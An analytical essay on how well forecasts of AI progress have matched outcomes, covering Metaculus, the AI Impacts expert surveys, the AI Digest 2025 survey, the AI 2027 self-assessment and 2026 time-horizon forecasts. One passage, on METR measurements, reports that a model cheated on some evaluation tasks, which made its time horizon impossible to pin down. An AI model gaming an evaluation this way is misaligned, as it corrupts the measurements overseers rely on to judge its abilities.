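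In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its record on AI questions, partly in reply to a claim that its forecasts were close to chance. The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with a numerical or date answer. It graded the yes-or-no forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.207, and the site's weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with good records, scored 0.182.

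A score of 0.207 is only slightly better than 0.25, but it is hard to do much better when the events are truly uncertain. In the review's simulations, a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The crowd did better on the other 88 questions, scoring 0.096 on a comparable measure, against 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely.

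The crowd's forecasts were informative, but less so for AI than for most subjects. On another measure, where higher is better, forecasts in the tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. The comparison is partly unfair to the AI forecasters, because many of their questions closed more than a year before the answer was known.

The review measured accuracy but not whether the misses ran in one direction, so it can't settle whether progress is systematically underpredicted. In the discussion that followed, a co-author said the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions, where it scored worst. This fits the 2021 count, in which 14 of 16 outcomes fell outside the middle half of the forecast. The tournament provides only weak evidence of overconfidence, because its percentiles were spread evenly overall, though forecasts that were too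 high were usually far too high.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes the first of the AI Impacts surveys, in which Katja Grace, with John Salvatier and three collaborators, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The 352 participants each answered a random selection of the questions. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to.

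Levermore (2023) went through all 32 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Since "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to do the work, he compared what AI had publicly done by then with the chances the experts had given for the first five and a half years:

| Chance the experts gave | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
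| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 10 |

The experts had expected about nine milestones, and AI had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21. It worsened to about 0.27 when Levermore made every forecast 1.5 times slower, and to 0.29 when every forecast was 1.5 times faster. This suggests that the experts had the overall pace about right, though the scores move in jumps because Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest of the survey's three levels, 10%, 50% and 90%.

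The experts were less good at saying which tasks would go quickly. Six milestones arrived although the experts had thought them less likely than not:

- writing simple Python code from a specification
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions with no settled answer
- transcribing speech
- explaining a computer's moves in a game
- making a new video of a scene from a different angle

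These six account for about 70% of the total penalty in the Brier score. Most of them involve language or code.

Four milestones were late, meaning that the experts had given AI at least an even chance of reaching them by 2023 and it had not. Three were games: StarCraft, Angry Birds, and Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice. The fourth, folding laundry, was the only physical task whose median forecast date had passed, at about the end of 2021. The other two physical tasks, assembling any LEGO set and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot, had median dates in 2026, so a scorer in 2023 could not yet judge them.

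### How much do these verdicts depend on the judge?

Deciding whether an AI "writes a good history essay" takes more judgment than reading a benchmark score. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's analysis, readers disputed at least six of the 32 verdicts, and Levermore changed two. He changed StarCraft from reached to not reached because the best system beat 99.8% of human players but didn't clearly beat the champions. He changed explaining game moves from not reached to reached after ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves well. The total stayed at ten, but the Brier score got about 0.02 worse. He left the history essay as a failure, noting that counting it as a success would raise the total to 11 and the Brier score to 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

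Some of the late milestones may already have been feasible, because the experts predicted what laboratories could do, while Levermore could only check what they had done. Angry Birds looks like an easy game for modern methods, since each shot gets a clear score, and no AI had beaten the best humans most likely because no leading laboratory had seriously tried. Levermore estimated a 40–50% chance that if laboratories had tried for a year, they would have achieved two of four outstanding milestones: Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari games, laundry, and learning Go from as few games as a human plays. If some of the late milestones were feasible, the experts' balanced record would tilt toward underprediction, but not by much, because only four milestones were overdue.

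In his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander independently scored the same survey and reached a similar result. He compared the date each milestone arrived with the experts' median date and counted six early and six late. Read literally, his table has six early and eight late, but three of the eight missed by a year or less. Either way, there is no sign that experts in 2016 were generally too cautious. They put the history essay in 2023, the year he judged that AI had managed it.

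### Nine early and none late

The 2022 survey repeated the questions with mostly different researchers and seems to show the reverse. Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived before these experts' median dates and none that arrived after.

That comparison has the same flaw as the date questions on Metaculus. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, and Alexander was writing in June 2023, so every milestone AI had reached by then was early and none could yet be late. Even if the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the count would have included only early milestones, as "nine to nothing" did.

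Nine of the 32 milestones arrived, and Alexander reports that the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving that soon. If all 32 had had a 10% chance, we would expect about three to arrive. Nine is a lot more than that, even after allowing for the fact that ChatGPT alone accounted for five.

AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began, so the answers for those three were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. A program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, yet the median answer for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Grace had kept the old questions so that the surveys could be compared, and some respondents may have assumed that anything they were asked to predict hadn't happened yet. That assumption can't explain the errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached, because ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey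 closed. The experts had put those five milestones four to ten years away.

One group of experts did well in 2016, and a similar group did very badly six years later. Alexander attributes this to many of them having no real model of when AI would be able to do a task and giving whatever number of years sounded reasonable. An expert who always says "about six years" will be right in some periods and wrong in others. The predicted dates support this explanation. Between the two surveys, the date for the typical milestone moved three years later, although AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime. The 2016 answers also look suspicious. For 15 of the 32 milestones the median was exactly ten years, and all six that arrived unexpectedly early were among those 15.

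If Alexander is right, the good result for 2016 was partly luck and is weak evidence that experts can forecast AI, but it still counts against the claim that they always underpredict progress.

People can easily confuse the two surveys when retelling their results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* supports its claim that AI has consistently surprised experts with two milestones, writing a history essay and looking up easily found facts, which it says experts expected to "take years to achieve". That is accurate for the 2022 survey, but by the 2016 survey's forecasts, AI reached the essay milestone on time and the factual one a year late.

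### The 2023 survey

The third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents and seven new tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that expected dates for the 32 older tasks had moved only about one year earlier on average since 2022, despite the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that the dates for 11 of those tasks had moved later. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey now had later dates. They treat the survey as one noisy source among several and doubt that their respondents are accurate forecasters in general, partly because small changes in wording shifted the answers so much.

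The new tasks included those with the longest forecasts on the list. The median forecast was 17 years for installing the electrical wiring in a new house and 27 years (2050) for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. If AI manages one of these tasks early, the forecast immediately counts as a miss.

It takes much longer to find out that a forecast was too early than that it was too late. For example, we can't know that the forecast for house wiring was too early until 2040. Until then, anyone who scores only the slow tasks that have been settled will find that AI did every one of them sooner than forecast.

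### Why the mix of questions decides the answer

The sets agree on more than their headline results suggest. Tournament forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing hardware and paper counts. In 2016, researchers underestimated progress in language and code but overestimated it in games and on the one physical task that had come due. The crowd's ranges were also much too narrow on the numerical questions in the 2021 count, though the tournament shows this less clearly. The 2022 survey lacks this balance of overestimates and underestimates, and it had the least time between forecasts and scoring.

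When forecasters err in opposite directions on different subjects, their overall result depends on the mix of questions. For example, their average outcome percentile might be 65 on benchmarks and 35 on everything else. A tournament with equal numbers of each would average 50 and find no bias. If three-quarters of the questions were about benchmarks, the average would be 57.5, which with 69 independent questions would be enough to report that forecasters underpredict AI progress. If only a quarter were, the average would be 42.5, and the same forecasters would appear to overpredict it.

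On benchmark questions, the complete record up to 2023 suggests that forecasters underpredicted progress. But most of that evidence comes from one part of one tournament, in a period when a handful of language models moved many scores together. The record up to 2023 gives little support to the broader claim that people underestimate AI in general.

Two newer complete sets of forecasts cover only 2025. Epoch AI scored the AI Digest survey, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. The forecasters in both sets had already seen the surprises of 2022 and 2023, and progress did not generally exceed the forecasts in either set.

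## How accurate were the forecasts made for 2025?

Forecasts for 2025 came much closer to the results than the 2021 forecasts had. The AI Digest survey is the fuller of the two records. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland created it because people were arguing at the end of 2024 about whether AI progress was about to stall (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Eli Lifland had taken part in the Hypermind contest, and he and Romeo Dean work at the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*.

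Five of the survey's 11 questions were about benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Four were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were, one was about AI companies' revenue, and one was about public concern. People could skip questions, and each benchmark question got between 345 and 380 answers.

The organisers promoted the survey through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, so the 421 respondents were not a random sample. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Nine in ten expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

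### The five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 programming problems from real software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
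| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

RE-Bench is a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Each problem comes with working code for the system to improve. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so a system that beats the expert scores above 1.

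The pace ratio for Cybench is 1.74 because the best score rose by 47 points and the median forecast implied a rise of 27. The five ratios average 1.19, and their median is 1.06.

Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast. With unbiased forecasts and independent questions, at least four out of five would be above it about 19% of the time, so the count is no real evidence of bias. Two of the four were also so close to the forecast that their direction hardly matters. The largest error was 20 points, compared with 37.6 points for MATH in the first year of the Hypermind contest, which had a similar lead time.

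### What o3 did to the forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. The announcement raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%, which was already above the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025.

The organisers later ranked 413 of the respondents, 138 of whom had answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low in the earlier group (around 11%) and about 10 points too high in the later one (around 51%). The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right, but only because the survey happened to stay open long enough to mix the two groups in the right proportions.

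If the survey had closed the day before the announcement, FrontierMath would have become another well-known underprediction, with progress more than four times as fast as forecast. The median forecast would have been too high if the survey had opened the day after, with a pace ratio of about 0.6. The pace ratio of 1.02 in the table is therefore poor evidence that anyone could foresee progress on FrontierMath.

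The later group's error came partly from a difference in who ran the tests. The organisers based their 24% estimate on what OpenAI had reported, but Epoch AI's tests decided the final result, and Epoch AI's own best score for o3 was closer to 18.7%. People who reasoned upward from 24% were therefore starting from a more generous measure.

On SWE-bench Verified, the pace ratio falls from 0.78 to 0.56 if o3's score is used as the starting point. The median forecast was too high either way, as scores stalled near 80%. The organisers took several weeks to update the reference figures after o3's announcement, so some respondents kept using 55% as their starting point, which should have made the forecasts lower.

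People who answered late had an advantage because they had seen more news, so a ranking that ignores the date partly reflects when people answered. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered before o3 and came 41st overall. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), he was eighth among the 138 people who had answered that early.

### Corrections to the scores

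Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and described the forecast as fairly close. It later corrected the outcome to 72.6%, which doubled the error from 6.3 to 12.6 points and raised the pace ratio from 1.18 to 1.35. In its summary, Epoch AI named Cybench as the one exception to a good set of forecasts, but that description fits the original OSWorld figure better than the corrected one. After the correction, the median forecast was clearly too low on two benchmarks and somewhat too high on one.

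The corrected OSWorld score of 72.6% was also just above the 72.4% that computer science students scored. But the 24.5% and 72.6% scores come from partly different tests, because the maintainers revised most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change.

The survey listed the best score on Cybench as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45%. Binksmith and colleagues say they weren't aware of that result while the survey was running. If respondents had known about it and still expected a gain of 27 points, their median forecast would have been 72% and the error would have been 10 points instead of 20. The out-of-date starting score may therefore explain about half of the largest error in the survey.

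The pace ratio doesn't show this. Replacing 35% with 45% in the formula, while leaving the forecast at 62%, raises the ratio from 1.74 to 2.18. This makes the forecasters look worse because the formula assumes they knew the true starting score, which in this case they didn't.

Some of the remaining Cybench error came from guesses about what companies would publish. Several respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because those scores would attract scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company ran.

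The RE-Bench outcome may be too low. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which were not tested, might have scored higher. A higher score would mean that this forecast, which looks almost exact, was also too low. Overall, the survey leaned slightly toward underprediction, but far less than the 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU did.

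### Whether the ranges were wide enough

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Epoch AI counted how many of these ranges did contain it:

| Benchmark | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |

The average is about 81%, almost exactly what it should be, whereas the crowd's ranges in the 2021 count of Metaculus questions were far too narrow.

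This result is less impressive than it looks because the nearly 700 ranges covered only five outcomes, which were not fully independent. Fewer than 40% of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and those who did were probably more careful than the rest. The OSWorld figure may also predate the correction, in which case the true share could be lower.

### Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra answered the survey on December 13, 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, and came third. Cotra's forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3's score exceeded the forecast almost immediately.

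The crowd's median was too low on both Cybench and OSWorld, so Cotra's forecast was almost certainly above the crowd's on at least one of them. The same score could therefore show surprisingly fast progress relative to the crowd's forecast but surprisingly slow progress relative to Cotra's. Cotra's third place suggests that her errors were modest compared with other respondents'.

Cotra's account of earlier years is more relevant to selective memory. Cotra recalled underestimating benchmark progress but added that this was "hard to say" without clear registered predictions. In 2025, the first year with a written record, Cotra overestimated progress. One year is too little to show that the recollection was wrong, and Cotra's software engineering forecasts for 2026 soon looked too low. But many people's sense that they always underestimate AI must also rest on memory rather than written forecasts.

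### How the AI 2027 grade is built

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. A self-assessment in February 2026 graded its predictions for 2025, counting only what had happened by the end of December. The headline figure was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, meaning that about six months' worth of the scenario happened in nine months. That would put the world about three months behind schedule.

The result for the same 15 predictions varies from 58% to 84% with how they are combined. The headline figure averages over subjects, and the AI Futures Project gives a range of 58–66% for this method, depending on the type of average. Weighting all the predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

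The authors prefer the lower figures, which give less weight to computing power, because they see computing power as a less central sign of AI progress than what the systems can do. That is a sensible reason, but it makes the headline result depend on a judgment about which predictions matter. Some of the groups also have serious problems.

The lowest known grade, 17%, is for how much AI speeds up AI research. Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so both the prediction and the outcome are educated guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the grade is so low mainly because they now think AI was helping researchers less when they wrote the scenario than they believed at the time.

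For example, suppose a scenario has AI making research 20% faster in April and 50% faster by December, a gain of 30 points. Its authors later decide that the true figures were 0% and 25%. The speed-up therefore grew by 25 points, or 83% of the predicted gain. But measured from the original 20%, it grew by only 5 points, which gives a grade of 17%.

One of the authors conceded in a reply on the AI Futures Project's comment pages that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. The scenario came out before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors were still wrong about how much AI was helping in early 2025, so they should lose marks somewhere. But that error concerns conditions at the time of the forecast, and the 65% is supposed to measure how fast things changed afterward.

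The accuracy of the coding forecast depends on which version we grade. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take humans. At an 80% success rate, the coding time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model that matched the scenario's timing. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, but that curve contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw the published curve, so it seems fair to grade that one, even if the model behind it did better.

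The scenario's overestimate of the pace of progress is clearest for benchmark scores. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The gain was 2.5 points instead of 13, a pace ratio of 0.19. As in the survey, the ratio depends heavily on the starting score, and counting from 55% would give 0.65. The prediction was too high from either starting point, and the best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

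*AI 2027* was more accurate on OSWorld. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, weeks rather than months late. The review used a revised version of the benchmark, which it treated as interchangeable with the original.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put progress at roughly 70–90% of its predicted pace, using 75% as the main figure. The rise from 65% to 75% is not a reliable measure of faster AI progress, because the project also changed what it graded. It removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. It also began grading the speed-up from publicly available AI separately from the speed-up inside companies.

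*AI 2027* also described one detailed future rather than a median forecast, and at least one author thought that future would probably arrive later. In the model runs that match the scenario, AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, so he expected slower progress than it described. A grade below 100% shows that events lagged behind the scenario, but it doesn't show that the scenario's authors are biased toward predicting too much.

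### Were these forecasters too bullish to tell us much?

Both records come from people who expected unusually fast progress. Epoch AI thinks the survey's respondents were probably more bullish about the near future of AI than almost anyone else. If people like that get benchmark scores about right, the forecasts of people who expect less progress could easily be too low. The survey is therefore compatible with the claim that most experts underestimate AI, and it can't replace a survey of ordinary machine-learning researchers.

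The survey responses weaken this objection a little. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. If only very bullish people could forecast 2025 correctly, the first group should have been more accurate. But most of the less bullish respondents still expected human-level AI by 2040, so the comparison provides little evidence about real sceptics.

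People who think human-level AI is far off may still expect high benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. He and Lifland disagree largely about how well benchmark scores measure progress toward it. Someone with Erdil's view could predict the same scores as Lifland and draw a different conclusion from them. The respondents' early dates for human-level AI therefore don't prove that their benchmark forecasts were higher than other experts' would have been.

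The survey rules out the broad claim that everyone underestimates benchmark progress. Hundreds of people made forecasts a year ahead, and their medians were not consistently far too low. Some of the most successful forecasters predicted too much progress. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, who came tenth, did worst relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench Verified, where his forecast was too high.

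The same people underestimated some other outcomes. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's danger rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would rise. The organisers counted the rating as having risen, although in May 2025 they had planned to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

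Public concern grew more slowly than the respondents expected. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

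## How have forecasts made since late 2025 held up?

People who made forecasts for 2026 could know that earlier forecasts had often been too low and that the benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been about right. Most of their forecasts for software and mathematics have again been too low. The clearest exception is a forecast that its author raised sharply in March, which now looks too high.

Several of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as a mix of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

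| Forecast | Date made | Median forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts: FrontierMath score by 2030 | June–November 2025 | 75% | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |
| LEAP experts: AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | June–November 2025 | 60% chance | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI, November 2026 |
| LEAP experts: LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | November 20–December 20, 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
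| Cotra: 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | January 14, 2026 | 24 hours | About a work week |
| Cotra's revision of that forecast | March 5, 2026 | Over 100 hours | About a work week |
| LEAP experts: 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | April 20–May 11, 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on May 8, and almost certainly higher since |

### Cotra's two forecasts

In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which completed software tasks of that length about half the time. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

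Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. That increase already amounted to more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. In March she wrote that her forecast felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra also worked out what she would have predicted in January by simply extending a trend:

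horizon at the end of 2026 = 5 hours × 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Period the trend comes from | Doubling time | Doublings in 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 1.7 | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 3.1 | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 3.4 | 54 hours |

She used a rule of thumb she remembered, two doublings a year, rather than any of these exactly. That gives 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. Her median implies a doubling time of about 5.3 months. She had taken the 118-day trend seriously, but its result of 43 hours was above her 80th percentile, so both her median and her range were too low.

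The starting point was also slightly wrong. Cotra counted from the beginning of January, but Opus 4.5 came out on November 24. Counting from that date adds five weeks and raises the three results to about 19, 53 and 68 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also already available, and METR later measured it at 6.6 hours, according to *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026). As with MATH in 2022 and Cybench in 2025, the forecast started from a figure below what existing models could do.

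*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and the success rate is METR's usual 50%, the result is at about the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, so the forecast was too low but not badly wrong.

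The March forecast has so far been too high. Measured in doublings, it has missed by more than the January forecast, since 40 hours is about 1.3 doublings below March's 100 hours and 0.7 doublings above January's 24. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months starting from Opus 4.5, it would reach about 64 hours by December 31, and the January forecast would then be further off.

The March guess probably overshot because it started from an unusually high measurement. At 3.5 months per doubling, a horizon of 5 hours in late November would have grown to about 8 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, but METR estimated 12 hours for that model. Continuing from 12 hours at the same rate gives almost exactly 100 by the end of December. If the Opus 4.6 estimate was high partly by luck, or the model was better than the trend predicted, the extrapolation carried that excess forward for another ten months.

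Results that week also varied greatly by company. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, and akimakimov lists the Codex model at 6.5 hours, slightly below GPT-5.2. Disappointing models like this one don't affect forecasts about the state of the art, which are scored only against the best result.

Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about ten times a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. By November there was no sign of a slowdown, though the prediction could still prove right for 2027.

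### Measuring models that solve almost everything

Cotra's forecasts are hard to score with any precision because METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well when there are many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

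When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that relatively few were beyond the latest models. The set had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6, usually given six attempts at each, solved 14 at least once and four every time. People had been timed on only five of the 19, and METR had estimated the times for the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts just five tasks of 16 hours or longer among all 228.

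The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would make it no better than Opus 4.5, while the high end would already put it past all of Cotra's extrapolations for the end of the year. The interval covers about 3.6 doublings, or roughly a year of progress at the recent pace. Opus 4.6 was probably a real improvement, but nobody could tell from this measurement whether Cotra's forecast was behind by a few weeks or almost a year.

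Small choices in the analysis also matter more when few hard tasks remain. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after fixing a mistake in its regularization, a statistical penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to a March note on METR's modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), the fix lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

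A much larger problem arose in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert gives three results for the same model:

- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if the scorer leaves those attempts out
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considered none of these figures robust. If GPT-5.6 Sol had held the record when Cotra's question resolved, her median of 24 hours could have been double METR's estimate or less than a tenth of it, depending only on how METR treated the cheating.

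The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human completion times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

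Cotra's forecast is safer to score as a growth rate than as a number of hours. If METR's human times are all off by the same factor, the starting and ending horizons change but their ratio doesn't. She expected the horizon to grow about 4.8 times, from 5 hours to 24, and it has grown about eight times. The comparison is still rough because METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the same model might score differently on the new set. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate.

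A doubling in time horizon does not always represent the same improvement in AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models would have passed through the easy stretch quickly, so a forecaster who included it in a trend might overestimate the speed of later progress.

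Longer tasks would help, but writing good ones is difficult. Cotra gives the example of a test with 10,000 simple arithmetic problems, which would take one person about 83 hours but is really 10,000 tasks of 30 seconds each. METR's tasks avoid this problem because they are hard to split up. Projects lasting months can usually be divided among several people, so the time one person would need may no longer measure how difficult the projects are.

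On an ordinary benchmark, the maximum score makes an underprediction look smaller than it was. If forecasters predict 90% and the best model scores 98%, the signed error is 8 points. It could not have exceeded 10, even if the model could have solved much harder problems. A time horizon has no maximum, so uncertainty about the model's ability shows up as a wide interval instead.

### LEAP and the eight-hour task

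LEAP's experts forecast METR's stricter measure, the 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public predicted 3. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours.

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast and covered about 84% of the gain the experts expected by December. If the 80% horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, like the main trend, it was about 11 hours in late November.

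Another method gives an even higher estimate of 26.7 hours for September 1. It uses scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks to infer what METR would have measured. Naam cites this estimate as an example of a misleading extrapolation. It is about four times the other estimate for the same date, but both are well above 3.4 hours.

The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about 216 days, almost the same as METR's old 2019–2025 trend of 212 days. By April 2026, there was already good evidence that the trend had become much faster. Like Cotra in January, the panel seems to have given too much weight to the long-run average, though the institute's summary does not show how each expert reached an answer.

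The experts were even more cautious about what would happen next. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, which would happen by September 2027 on the old trend and around October 2026 at the recent pace. The median forecast implies that each doubling would soon take about three years.

Superforecasters predicted 2028 for the same milestone, which was closer than the experts' forecast. In the XPT, they had been further from the outcomes than the experts on every AI question. One benchmark isn't enough to show that superforecasters have become better at forecasting AI, but it is evidence that they don't always expect less AI progress than specialists.

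### Five problems out of fifteen

The LEAP forecast that failed fastest was for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey.

GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 problems, and 14% would have been about two, so the difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. That is unlikely for any particular model, but companies release many models and the organisers regularly replace the problems. The forecasting question uses the best score, so a single lucky result can raise it permanently, even if later models do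 worse on a new set.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole miss. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's report noted that when the survey began, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that combined their abilities would have scored 20%, already above the median forecast. Steinhardt used the same kind of reasoning for MMLU in 2022.

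The reader drew a more modest conclusion, because GPT-5.2 had added only two problems to the three that earlier models could already solve between them. This seems fair as a description of AI progress as a whole. But the forecast was still wrong, because it was about the best single model, whose score rose from one problem to five. The pace ratio is about 3.6.

A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, so some individuals may have done well even though the median forecasts were too low.

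### FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize

The experts' mathematics forecasts were for much later dates. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast for FrontierMath was a score of 75% by 2030, compared with 50% for the public. They also report that 23% of experts expected the benchmark to be saturated by then, meaning that their own median forecasts were at least 90% on its three main tiers of difficulty. The 23% is a share of experts, not the probability the panel gave to saturation.

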